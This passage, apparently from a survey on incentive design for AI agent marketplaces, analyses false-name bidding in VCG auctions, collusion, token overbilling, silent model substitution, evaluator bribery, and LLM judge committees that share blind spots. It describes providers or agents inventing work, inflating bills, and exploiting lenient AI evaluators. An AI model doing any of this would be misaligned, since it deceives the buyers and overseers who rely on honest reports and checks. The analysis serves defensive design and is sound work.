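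The attack works because VCG counts the same contribution twice. Together, the two names raise the reported total from 8 to 14. Removing either one would bring it back to 8, so VCG credits each with the whole 6.

The studio is taking a risk, though, because its profit depends on guessing the lab's value correctly. If that value were 13, the two names would still win, but they would pay 6 each, and the studio would spend 12 on hours worth 7 to it. It profits only if the lab's value is below 10.50. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) likewise attributes the attack it describes to bidders having full information about each other. An operator that publishes past bids would make the studio's guess easier.

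In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, the attacker values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival offers 12 for the pair. The attacker wins both goods whether it bids under one name or two, but it pays 12 under one name and 5 + 5 = 10 under two. The goods still go to the bidder that values them most, so the second name only reduces the seller's revenue.

Providers can do the same when an operator buys work. Suppose a job worth 150 has two parts, and one provider would do both for 60. A second provider, whose cost for both is 80, should lose. But it enters under two names, each offering to do a different part for free. Both names win, and VCG pays each of them 60, the highest price at which it could have won. The second provider receives 120 for work that costs it 80. Suyama and Yokoo find that multiple identities can also exploit a VCG-type rule for purchases where quality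 counts as well as price.

An agent can also use several identities to collect more in referral payments. Suppose an operator can reach a buyer only through an agent that passes on news of a sale. The buyer values the item at 1 and the agent values it at 0. *Characterizations of Network Auctions and Generalizations of VCG* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that VCG then pays the agent 1 for the referral and charges the buyer nothing. If the agent poses as a chain of ten identities, removing any one of them breaks the chain, so VCG pays 1 to each of the ten. Xiao and colleagues propose a variant that withstands such replicas and never runs a deficit, but it does not always sell to the highest bidder.

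### Why no efficient rule resists false names

A better payment formula would not solve the problem, because Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof rule for selling several goods together can always give them to the bidders who value them most. They assume that values are private, that utility equals value minus payment, that some bidder can use a second identity, and that the auction admits bidders like the lab, which want the pair or nothing. The result holds even if the rule treats identities differently.

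The cluster auction shows why. Suppose first that two separate firms each want one hour and value it at 7, while the lab wants both hours and values the pair at 8. An efficient rule must give the hours to the two firms. It must do so even if the first firm's value is only slightly above 1, because the second firm's 7 brings the total to just over 8. At that value, the first firm would refuse to pay more than about 1. The rule therefore cannot charge it more than that when its value is 7 either, or the firm would report the lower value. The same applies to the second firm, so together they pay at most about 2.

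If a single firm that values each hour at 7 and the pair at 14 replaces the two firms, it should win both hours. The rule can again charge it at most about 2, because otherwise it would split into two names and imitate the first case. But the studio could then claim to be this firm and pay about 2 for a pair that it values at 7 and that should have gone to the lab. An efficient rule that gives the single firm no reason to split therefore gives the studio a reason to misreport its values.

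The conflict disappears for some kinds of goods. VCG is false-name-proof if a new bidder never adds more to the total value when more rivals are present, a condition that Yokoo and colleagues call concavity. The cluster auction violates it because one of the studio's names adds nothing to the reported total alone but adds 6 once the other name is there. Concavity holds when the goods are identical and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. When the goods differ, a bidder can sometimes profit from a second name even if every bidder has diminishing values, as an example in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows. An operator may therefore be safe using VCG to sell interchangeable hours of computing, but not to sell tasks that depend on each other.

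Where the conflict remains, much of the possible value can be lost. According to *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019), under reasonable conditions, a false-name-proof auction of *m* goods achieves at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible total value in the worst case, or one fifth for nine goods. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010) mentions a rule whose worst case matches the theoretical limit.

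VCG itself may often do better than this despite false names, and *VCG Under False-name Attacks* suggests that it could perform well where bidders reach an equilibrium. But many of the encouraging results assume that bidders never risk a loss, as *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* points out. The studio risks a loss when it bids 7 for single hours that are worthless to it. A cautious firm might not try this, but an operator has no reason to expect caution from an uncertified agent.

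### Deciding in advance when to sell a bundle

An operator could make false names useless by always selling everything as one package, which turns the sale into a single-item auction. This is wasteful when different bidders want different items. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol against False-name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) presents the Leveled Division Set (LDS) auction, which sells items separately when it is safe. The operator announces a reserve price for each item before the bidding. With two items, how they are sold depends on how many bidders offer at least the sum of the reserves for the pair.

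If two or more bidders offer at least the sum of the reserves for the pair, the highest bidder gets it and pays the second-highest offer. If nobody does, the operator sells the items separately, each for at least its reserve. If exactly one bidder does, nobody else gets anything, and that bidder gets whichever is better for it: the pair at the sum of the reserves, or whatever it would have won in a separate sale.

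Suppose the cluster operator sets a reserve of 3.75 per hour, or 7.50 for the pair. Only the lab's offer for the pair reaches that sum, so the lab gets both hours for 7.50, and the studio's two bids of 7 win nothing. More generally, an owner that wins both items under separate names pays at least the sum of the two reserves. Whenever an owner can win both items this way, it could have bought the pair under a single name for exactly that sum.

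What the LDS auction gives up is efficiency. Yokoo and colleagues illustrate this with a reserve of 50 per item and three bidders.

| Bidder | First item | Second item | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80 | 0 | 110 |
| E | 0 | 80 | 105 |
| F | 60 | 0 | 60 |

D and E both offer more than 100 for the pair, so D gets it for 105. The total value is 110, although giving D the first item and E the second would have produced 160.

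If E valued the pair at only 80, D would be the only bidder above 100. D could buy the pair for 100 and gain 10, or buy the first item for 60 and gain 20, so it gets the first item. The second item stays unsold, even though E would pay up to 80 for it. The operator cannot sell it to E, because the original E, which values the pair at 105, could then claim to value the pair at 80 and get the second item for 50.

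How much value this loses depends on the reserve prices. In simulations with ten bidders, each with a 70 per cent chance of wanting only one of the two items, Yokoo and colleagues report an average total value of 1.78 for the efficient allocation and 1.50 for always selling the pair together. The LDS auction does better than selling the pair when the reserves are suitable, but badly chosen reserves can prevent any sale. At 5 per hour, for example, neither the lab nor the studio could buy anything. With more than two items, the operator must also decide in advance which bundles to try and in what order. *Bundle Design in Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* presents a method for this.

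### Making identities cost something

Free identities also restrict how an operator can award a single job. If the operator drew lots to give newcomers a chance, an owner could enter many times under different identities. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, consider rules that always allocate the item, treat bidders alike, charge nothing to a bidder that reports a value of zero, and are truthful in dominant strategies. They prove that, of these rules, only the second-price auction with random tie-breaking gives nobody a reason to add an identity.

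The core of their proof is an argument by contradiction. Suppose one bidder values an item at 20, all the others value it at 10, and the rule always gives the others a 10 per cent chance between them. If the high bidder adds a name that bids 10, making *n* low bids, the new name wins with probability 0.1/*n*. The high bidder then pays at most 10 for an item worth 20, so the extra name is worth at least 1/*n* on average. To discourage it, the rule must give the high bidder at least that much more against *n* − 1 rivals than against *n*. Added up from one rival to a large crowd, these differences are at least 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This sum grows without limit, but nobody can gain more than 20 from an item worth 20. The highest bidder must therefore win almost every time in a large crowd, and Pan and colleagues extend this conclusion to small auctions.

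A lottery becomes possible again if using extra identities only has to be unprofitable on average when everyone else is honest and uses one identity. Pan and colleagues construct such a lottery, which chooses at random among all bidders above a threshold. The guarantee is weak for an open marketplace, where other participants may also be using false names.

An operator could instead make identities expensive. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) treats the cost of an identity as a variable, *c*. Ordinary mechanism design implicitly sets *c* to infinity, while most work on false names sets it to zero. In the paper's example, a reward of 10 is split equally among all identities, so an owner with *x* identities, facing *y* others, earns 10*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*. With *c* = 0.10 and *y* = 3, the owner earns 2.40 with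 one identity, 3.80 with two, and the most with fourteen.

A cost of 1.50 per identity would make a second identity pointless here, but an honest participant would then keep only 1 of its 2.50 share. Deterring second identities for any number of rivals requires a cost of about 1.67. With seven participants, that cost exceeds the honest share of 1.43, so nobody would join.

The operator could also charge nothing and reduce the reward as identities join, which Mazorra Roig and Della Penna call pie shrinking with crowding. To ensure that no one gains from a second identity, each share must fall by at least half whenever an identity joins. If a lone participant would receive 10, four would get at most 1.25 each, and at least half the reward would go unpaid.

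An entry fee has similar drawbacks in an auction. To make the studio's attack unprofitable, the cluster operator would have to charge at least 2.50 per identity, but the lab earns only 1 when both bid honestly. Fees therefore shut out participants with small margins. They also have to rise with the value of what is sold. If the hours were worth a hundred times as much, the fee would have to be 250. A one-off registration fee is weaker still because owners may buy identities from somebody else, at a price that Mazorra Roig and Della Penna expect to follow supply and demand.

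Stake-weighting allocates influence by the amount of money deposited rather than the number of accounts. Kleros, a blockchain service for settling disputes, draws jurors in proportion to their deposits. As Sun and colleagues explain, an owner that divides a fixed deposit among ten accounts does not increase its total weight. But stake-weighting excludes capable agents whose owners have little capital, and a rich owner can buy a large share of the influence. Bittensor, a network that rewards machine-learning work, also weights influence by stake, but it ranks validators by stake to decide which get permits, so Sun and colleagues credit it with Sybil resistance only among those it admits. Stake-weighting suits votes and shared rewards, but it doesn't help in the cluster auction, where the studio profits from splitting its bid, not from having more weight.

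Requiring proof of a distinct owner would stop the studio from entering twice, with little burden on honest bidders. It would exclude owners who cannot prove their identity or need to stay anonymous. It can also fail because, as Pan and colleagues note, a participant can ask a friend to take part on its behalf. For sales of several linked items, it still seems the best of these measures because it restores VCG's assumption that each bidder uses one identity, instead of trying to make the attack expensive.

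Running copies of an agent can be profitable even when splitting a bid is not. Suppose two providers sell the same service at no cost to themselves, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity sold. In equilibrium, each sells 4 at a price of 4 and earns 16. If one provider runs two agents, each committed to maximizing its own profit, each of the three sellers sells 3 at a price of 3 and earns 9, so the owner of two agents earns 18. If the other provider does the same, each owner earns about 11.50. An owner would gain nothing from a second agent if it could not commit its agents and instead steered both to maximize their joint profit. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna use this kind of quantity competition to show that credible commitments can break rules that otherwise withstand false names.

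### Separate owners who act together

Verifying owners does not stop two of them from agreeing on their bids. Yokoo describes using false names as a restricted form of collusion, in which the helpers have no interest of their own in the auction and act only for a side payment. Members of a wider coalition can have their own valuations. A rule is group strategy-proof if no group can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses.

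Yokoo and colleagues give an auction in which VCG is false-name-proof but not group strategy-proof.

| Bidder | First item | Second item | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| H | 9 | 10 | 18 |

If both are honest, each gets the item it prefers. G pays 8, because H would have received a value of 18 without G and now receives 10, and H pays 8 for the same reason. Each gains 2. If each instead claims to place no value on the other's item, the allocation stays the same, but neither pays anything and each gains 10. The seller's revenue falls from 16 to zero.

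G and H do not need to pay each other to keep this agreement, and neither would gain by breaking it. If G went back to reporting honestly, it would still pay nothing, and the only effect would be to make H pay 8 again. A reserve price of 7 per item would limit the damage, because each would then pay 7.

Side payments let a coalition recruit participants that would otherwise have no reason to help. In the earlier VCG auction for the invoice job, agent A received 70 for work that cost it 60. If B and C ask for 80 and 70, the full value of their tables, instead of their costs, their scores fall to zero and A receives 100. A can then pay them 10 each and keep a profit of 20, twice what it made before. The wholesaler, which used to keep 30, keeps nothing. If only B agrees, C's score of 25 still limits A's payment to 75. The coalition therefore has to buy off every close rival, which is harder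 when there are many.

Group strategy-proofness does not rule out such deals, because its definition does not account for payments between group members. Suppose an operator sells an item at a fixed price of 50 and draws the winner at random from everybody who reports a higher value. Yokoo and colleagues use a similar rule as an example of one that is group strategy-proof but not false-name-proof, since a bidder can improve its chances by entering several times. Bidders can also gain from side payments under this rule. If the only two bidders have values of 60 and 90, they expect to gain 5 and 20. If the second pays the first 10 to stay away, they gain 10 and 30. This particular deal costs the operator nothing and ensures that the item goes to the bidder that values it more, so the operator may not mind.

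*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) reports a related result by the economist Hervé Moulin. He found a rule that participants cannot exploit by splitting into several identities or merging into one, with a limited loss of efficiency. But he also showed that no such rule exists once participants can exchange money, which agents that can already pay each other automatically could easily do. Agents that interact repeatedly may also come to keep prices high without any agreement.

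Coalitions are harder to run, however, when identities are easy to create. Strangers who form a bidding ring must divide its gains among the members, but they cannot tell real rivals from false names that joined to collect a share. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that in a second-price auction with false names, no ring can be both efficient and resistant to such members, though less efficient rings are still possible. An operator that verified every owner and published the results would remove this obstacle.

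## Paying for work that is hard to check

An operator can verify every owner and hire the best provider and still not know whether that provider will do the work. The wholesaler sees only a finished table, not the model or the computing behind it. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard, when one side pays for steps that only the other side can observe. A truthful auction does not control what a provider does after winning.

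A provider can profit from hidden action by returning careless or invented work, running a weaker model than it advertised, or overstating the computing it used. Paying for the value delivered would make invented work unprofitable, but someone would first have to measure that value.

### Bills for tokens

Most providers of language models charge by the token, a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can break into tokens in several ways. If a model produces "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens instead of two for the same word. Competition can make this worse, since a dishonest provider can advertise half the price per token, report twice as many tokens, and take customers from an honest rival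 while earning the same on each answer.

Requiring providers to publish the probability of each token would help a little, because it would expose ways of splitting text into tokens that the model would hardly ever produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. But a provider can make money without finding the longest one. In tests on a small Llama model, a provider using a simple search could overcharge users by up to 11.2 per cent when the sampling settings allowed rare tokens, and by up to 0.28 per cent under the strictest settings.

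The proposed remedy is to change what the user pays for. Suppose the price of a text is the sum of its tokens' prices, and one way of splitting "Damascus" into tokens costs more than another. The provider would always report the more expensive split. Truthful reporting therefore requires every split to cost the same, including the split into single characters, so the price of a text must equal the sum of its characters' prices. If all characters cost the same, the only truthful additive rule is a flat price per character. The provider then earns less on text that needs many tokens per character, but it can keep its average margin by setting the right price.

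Charging by the character works because users can count the characters, but providers of reasoning models also charge for text that users never see. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a single call billed for 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens. A provider could invent hidden characters as easily as hidden tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) extends the concern to agent services, which can also inflate the number of calls they charge for.

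*CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted third party check the hidden counts. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a dishonest provider can pass this audit and two others like it, because all three rely on evidence the provider controls.

For the invoice job, the wholesaler can agree on a fixed price for the finished table, so that the provider gains nothing by overstating its token count. But the provider then keeps all the money it saves by using a weaker model.

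### Detecting a weaker model

A user who sees only text cannot inspect the model that produced it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several ways a provider could exploit this, such as compressing the advertised model or substituting another one for a random share of requests.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tests an audit for such partial substitution. The audit must distinguish substitution from honest changes to a model's output, such as a different temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. It then finds the one temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the answers that remain very surprising. A substitute model leaves such outliers, whereas honest changes in settings tend to shift all the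 answers together.

The audit wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a different model wrote a tenth of the answers, the audit detected it from 200 requests with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The probability was zero in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model. Even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers, the audit caught it 7 per cent of the time.

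The method needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't audit a model that its maker keeps private. Its evidence also covers a batch of requests, so it is of little use to a wholesaler buying one table. And since a dishonest provider can choose its substitute, the setting where the method detected nothing should concern an operator more than the 13 where it worked well.

### How large a deposit has to be

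A small chance of proof can still deter cheating if the provider has enough to lose. Suppose agent A, which receives 70 for the invoice job and would spend 60 on doing it properly, can invent the table at no cost. Cheating gains it *g* = 60. Let *q* be the probability that somebody proves the misconduct, and *b* the deposit that A then forfeits. If A keeps its fee, cheating changes its expected profit by

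*g* − *qb*.

This is negative when *b* > *g*/*q*. With *q* = 0.2, the deposit must exceed 300. If *q* falls to 0.02, it must exceed 3,000, and if *q* is zero, no deposit is large enough. A wholesaler that suspects an error but cannot prove it does not raise *q*.

If proof of cheating arrives while the payment is still in escrow, A loses its fee of 70 as well as its deposit, so a deposit of just over 230 is enough. Each job needs its own deposit, because if A takes ten jobs against a single deposit of 300, it can gain 600 by cheating on all of them and lose at most 300.

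Mistaken penalties are a bigger obstacle. Suppose an honest provider has a 5 per cent chance of losing its deposit because of a faulty judgement. Cheating then raises the chance of a penalty by only 0.15, so the deposit must exceed 60/0.15 = 400 to deter it. At that level, mistaken penalties cost A an average of 20 when it works honestly, which is more than its profit of 10, so the deposit also deters A from joining the market. Sun and colleagues therefore require a deposit scheme to satisfy individual rationality and budget balance, including any compensation for mistaken penalties.

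### Who looks for misconduct

Somebody has to do the checking that makes *q* positive. One way to arrange this is a challenge period, in which a result stands unless someone successfully contests it within a fixed time. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes such a protocol for agent work. A provider posts a deposit, anyone can put up money to challenge its result, and a verifier with its own deposit decides the dispute. Others can then challenge the verifier's ruling.

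Shi and Joo require each deposit to exceed *F*/*P*, where *F* is the cost of a challenge and *P* the estimated probability of an error. If a challenge costs 5 and the probability is 0.2, the deposit must exceed 25. A deposit of 30 makes challenging worthwhile, since the challenger expects to win 6 at a cost of 5. But if A has already received its fee, it saves 60 by cheating and forfeits only 30, so it profits even if someone catches it every time. To deter a provider, the deposit must also exceed *g*/*q*.

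Deposits also face a circular problem called the verifier's dilemma. If they stopped all cheating, challengers would find nothing and stop looking, and cheating would become safe again. Suppose checking a table costs a challenger 5, always exposes an invented one, and earns 100 when it does. If the provider gains 60 by inventing a table and loses a deposit of 300 when caught, then in equilibrium it cheats on one table in 20 and the challenger inspects one in five. Doubling the deposit would halve inspections without changing how often the provider cheats, whereas doubling the challenger's reward would halve the cheating.

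*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) finds the same problem in blockchain systems that accept results unless somebody contests them. When searching for errors is costly, honest behaviour is not incentive compatible, even with only one participant in each role. Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers to investigate even if they find nothing, which seems necessary for work that few people would otherwise check.

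A dishonest provider can also recover its deposit by challenging itself under a false name, if that challenger reports the misconduct first and receives the whole deposit. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) studies how to stop this when fewer than half of the challengers work for the provider. The goal is for honest challengers to cover their costs on average and for the provider to lose a set share of its deposit.

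Rewarding only one challenger works badly. If the cheat sells the first place in the queue, its own challenger can outbid everyone, because the payment goes back to the cheat. If a third party sells the place, honest challengers bid as much as the reward is worth and never recover the cost of finding the error. A random draw is fairer, but the reward must then grow with the number of challengers, because each has paid to check and only one is rewarded.

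Lee and colleagues get better results by splitting part of the deposit among all successful challengers and destroying the rest. Suppose the deposit is 300, the operator destroys half, and ten challengers share the other half. Each has spent 10 and receives 15. If the cheat controls four of them, it recovers 60 and loses 240. To make it lose 300, the operator would have to require a deposit of 375. Each share must also cover a challenger's costs, so twenty challengers would need a deposit of at least 400.

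The assumption that most challengers are honest is hard to defend where anyone can create new identities for free. If the cheating agent controlled nearly all the challengers, it would recover almost all of the deposit's shared half. Only the destroyed half would be a certain loss, so the deposit would have to be about 600.

### What the different checks establish

Challenge periods are one of four ways to decide whether work deserves payment. The table follows the comparison by Sun and colleagues.

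| Method | What it establishes | What it relies on | What can block an honest provider's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The output follows from a committed input by a stated computation | A sound proof system | The time and cost of producing the proof |
| Trusted hardware | Identified code produced the output on a protected chip | The chip's security and its signing keys | Slow processing, or security repairs that interrupt the service |
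| Challenge period | Nobody successfully contested the result in time | An honest challenger with enough money and skill | A dispute that outlasts the deadline |
| Evaluator | The evaluator approved | The evaluator's accuracy and independence, or the cost of corrupting it | A slow or silent evaluator |

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing its private data. The provider could prove that the advertised model, and not a weaker one, produced this exact table from the wholesaler's scans. The proof would still be valid if the model had misread a product code. To prove that the work meets the terms, the provider must include the terms in the statement it proves. This is possible for sorting a list, because a program can check the order and the contents. For the invoices, the provider could prove that the line items add up to the total,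 but could not easily prove that each one matches the scan.

Trusted hardware has the same limitation and also requires trust in the chip. Neither method establishes whether the token bill is accurate. According to Sun and colleagues, the proof and hardware systems they assessed don't provide authenticated measurements of the resources used on a particular task.

### How existing protocols perform

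In their October 2026 survey, Sun and colleagues rate 12 systems and standards on whether they provide these checks. They call support "restricted" when a guarantee covers only part of the requirement or depends on further assumptions, such as an honest evaluator.

| Guarantee | Full | Restricted | None | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad work does not pass | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Good work can get accepted in time and at a bearable cost | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
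| Others can verify the evidence behind a decision | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Three systems have restricted support for all three guarantees: the OKX payment proposal, the service marketplace Olas, and A402, a research prototype that uses trusted hardware to tie payment to execution. The agent marketplaces Fetch.ai and SingularityNET support none of them. AP2 and x402 do not support the first guarantee, but this is due more to their role as payment protocols than to a defect. The ratings are based mostly on documentation. They are also strict, so a buyer willing to trust a chip maker or an evaluator may find restricted support sufficient.

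Sun and colleagues tested the ERC-8183 escrow on a local copy of Ethereum's software. They asked for the SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each of four documents. A program can check a hash by recomputing it. The tests covered correct and incorrect submissions, mismatched inputs, wrongful rejections and evaluators that never responded.

| Who decides | Bad submissions paid | Good submissions paid |
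|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the evaluator's address | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that recomputes the hash, started by the marketplace operator | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

These figures describe what the escrow permits when an evaluator misbehaves, not how often evaluators misbehave. They also show that a correct check is not enough, because the program stopped every bad payment but half of the good submissions went unpaid until the provider could start the check itself. Transaction fees, measured in units of computation, were about 3 to 21 times as high for recomputing the hash on the blockchain as for an ordinary approval.

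Sun and colleagues also note that the blockchain record of an approval can be identical whether the work was good or bad. If that record is the only evidence, nobody can prove that an approval was wrong, so *q* in the deposit formula is zero.

### Bribing the evaluator

No program can recompute the value of a marketing plan or a legal summary, so an evaluator has to judge it. A dishonest provider may find it cheaper to bribe the evaluator than to do the work. ERC-8183 does not require a deposit from the evaluator, so the most it has to lose is its future business. If the evaluator has just registered, that business is worth almost nothing, and a bribe of 1 might be enough to release an escrow of 10,000.

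Sun and colleagues calculate how deposits change this. Suppose a committee must give *t* approvals before the escrow pays, and each evaluator forfeits a deposit *b* with probability *q* for a false approval. Each false vote costs its owner *qb* on average, so a briber has to pay at least that much for each of *t* votes. Bribery doesn't pay if *tqb* > *g*, or

*b* > *g*/(*tq*).

With a gain of 60, three required approvals and *q* = 0.2, each deposit must exceed 100. The result also covers a provider that owns some of the evaluators, because it bears their losses itself. It holds under these conditions:

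- Each evaluator commits a separate deposit to the job, before the operator draws the committee.
- The chance of a penalty is at least *q* for every false approval, even if the bribe fails to secure enough votes, and the penalty arrives within the job's time limit.
- The forfeited money leaves the coalition, so no accomplice can claim it.
- Honest evaluators reject bad work.
- A false approval earns no extra reward from the marketplace and saves the evaluator no effort.
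- Evaluators care only about expected money, and the briber can make binding promises.

The condition about effort looks doubtful for agents. An evaluator that approves a table without reading it saves the cost of reading. If that cost is 5, the briber can pay each evaluator 5 less, so the deposit must rise to 125. Uncertified agents may also have aims other than money, such as helping their maker's other products.

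The larger difficulty is *q*, because Sun and colleagues acknowledge that subjective tasks may provide no evidence of a false vote. In that case, the formula offers no protection, however large the deposit. They also warn that punishing false approvals but not false rejections encourages evaluators to reject whenever they are unsure, which harms honest providers.

### Paying evaluators when nobody knows the answer

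Peer prediction methods let an operator reward evaluators without ever learning the right answer. The operator pays each evaluator according to how its verdict compares with those of others who judged the same work.

Suppose half of all tables are good, and each of two evaluators, after reading a table, judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent. The operator pays each of them 10 if their verdicts match. An evaluator that thinks the table is good expects the other to agree with probability

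0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the other agent is honest, an agent that thinks the table is good earns 6.80 on average by reporting its true opinion and 3.20 by lying. The same holds when it thinks the table is bad, so honesty is an equilibrium.

Unfortunately, there are other equilibria. If both evaluators always answer "good", they match every time and earn 10 each without reading anything. Their answers reveal nothing about the work, yet they earn more than they would by being honest. Simple matching also stops rewarding honesty when most work is good. If nine tables in ten are good, an evaluator that finds a bad one expects the other to agree only 38 per cent of the time, so it earns more by calling the table good.

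The operator can repair both faults by deducting payment for agreement that would occur anyway. It pays 10 if the two evaluators' verdicts on the same table match, and subtracts 10 if one evaluator's verdict on that table matches the other's verdict on an unrelated one. Evaluators that always say "good" match in both comparisons and earn nothing. Honest evaluators in the first example earn 10 × (0.68 − 0.50) = 1.80. When nine tables in ten are good, an evaluator that finds a bad one now earns more by reporting it, because the other evaluator calls the same table bad 38 per cent of the time but an unrelated table only 26 per cent. If reading a table costs 3, the operator must raise the stake from 10 to about 17 to make reading worthwhile.

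This repair assumes that evaluators have nothing in common except the work they judge. Two agents built on the same model share its blind spots. If they always reach the same verdict and approve half of all tables, they earn 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 each, nearly three times what two careful, independent evaluators would earn. They would earn just as much if they both judged tables by their formatting. A careful evaluator paired with such an agent would earn nothing on average if formatting were unrelated to quality. The payments reward any signal that evaluators share, so they may encourage owners to choose the most popular model for their evaluators.

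### Committees that make the same mistakes

Larger committees suffer from the same problem. Let ρ be the correlation between two evaluators' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Sun and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent evaluators a committee of *n* is worth:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Nine evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent evaluators, in the sense that their share of wrong votes varies equally from job to job. Adding members helps very little, because a committee with this correlation is never equivalent to more than two independent evaluators.

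If each of nine independent evaluators is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a majority is wrong on only about 2 per cent of jobs. If all nine instead repeat a single verdict on a random half of the jobs and judge independently on the rest, each is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5 and the majority is wrong on about 11 per cent of jobs. Sun and colleagues use this construction to show that, for some committees, adding members never brings the majority's error rate below ρ times the individual error rate, which is 10 per cent here. Other committees with the same correlation may do better, but an operator can't assume so from the number of evaluators alone.

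They also tested 14 language models as evaluators, using answers to 120 requests from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness. People had rated 48 of the answers at least 3 out of 4, and the other 72 lower. The models saw the same rubric but not the ratings.

| Evaluator | Low-rated answers approved (of 72) | High-rated answers not approved (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
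| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The larger Qwen models approved fewer poor answers but also fewer good ones. Some models often failed to give a usable verdict. GLM-5.3 failed to give one 39 times, 38 of them because it reached its token limit.

Adding a second model did little to catch the first one's mistakes. When Sun and colleagues required both Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B to approve an answer, the number of low-rated answers that passed fell only from 19 to 17. Gemma did not vote against any of the 19, and the two that were blocked failed only because it gave no usable vote. Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, reduced the number to 13 when all three had to approve, but raised it to 34 under majority voting. Across the many majority-vote committees that Sun and colleagues formed from eight models, the typical number stayed at 44 or 45 whether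 the committee had one member or seven.

This does not measure ρ, because five of the eight models approved more than half of the low-rated answers on their own, and a majority vote among lenient evaluators will be lenient even if their errors are independent. Human helpfulness ratings are also an imperfect substitute for agreed contract terms, especially near the cutoff. Still, the results are a good reason for an operator to test a committee on work of known quality before relying on it.

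Deposits don't protect against errors that evaluators share. If the evaluators all use the same model, a provider that finds a style of writing the model always approves doesn't need to bribe anybody. Sun and colleagues show that the cheapest attack costs no more than inducing such an error, so once bribery costs more than that, larger deposits burden honest evaluators without making the marketplace safer.

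## Reputation and voluntary certificates

The wholesaler may discover only months later that its table is full of misread product codes. By then the escrow has paid out, and the wholesaler may not have the proof needed to make the provider forfeit its deposit. It can still hire another provider next time and warn other buyers. A provider that stands to lose enough business this way will do the work properly even if nobody checks it on delivery.

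### How much a good name has to be worth

Agent A makes a profit of 10 on each invoice job it does properly, and would save 60 by inventing a table. Let π be the profit on an honest job, *g* the one-off gain from cheating, and δ the probability that another job follows the current one. (δ can also include a discount for money that arrives later.) If A stays honest, its future jobs are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). If it cheats and every buyer hears about it, it never works again. Honesty therefore pays when

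*g* ≤ δπ/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, A's future jobs are worth 90, so it does not risk them to gain 60 by cheating. With δ = 0.8, they are worth only 40, and it cheats. The break-even value of δ is 6/7, or about 0.86. If buyers find out only half the time, A's expected loss at δ = 0.9 falls to 45, so it cheats.

Competition weakens this incentive. A earns 10 per job under the VCG rule because its best rival has a score of 30. If a rival with a score of 35 joined, A's profit would fall to 5 and its future jobs would be worth 45, less than it could gain by cheating once. An operator that relies on reputation has to leave providers some profit, in this case at least 6.67 per job, but a good auction among similar providers leaves them almost none.

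The condition also fails on the last job. An owner that plans to shut its agent down has no future profit to protect, unless it can sell the agent's name. A name with poor ratings would sell for little, so the chance to sell can keep the owner honest until it leaves. But the new owner may be less capable than the one that earned the ratings. Both effects could arise with ERC-8004 identities, which are transferable.

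### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

So far, we have assumed that A cannot return under a new name after cheating. If registration is free and buyers treat new names like old ones, A can cheat, register again and keep earning 10 per job. A then gains 60 from cheating and loses no future earnings, however large δ is.

A new name must therefore be worth less than an established one. Suppose every newcomer gives up an amount *d* on its first job. A cheat that re-registers loses *d* on its next job, which deters it only if δ*d* is at least *g*. With δ = 0.9, *d* must be at least 66.67, so a newcomer would have to do its first invoice job for 3.33 instead of 70 and lose 56.67 on it. An honest newcomer still earns a net 33.33 over its expected lifetime, but only if its owner can afford the loss on the first job.

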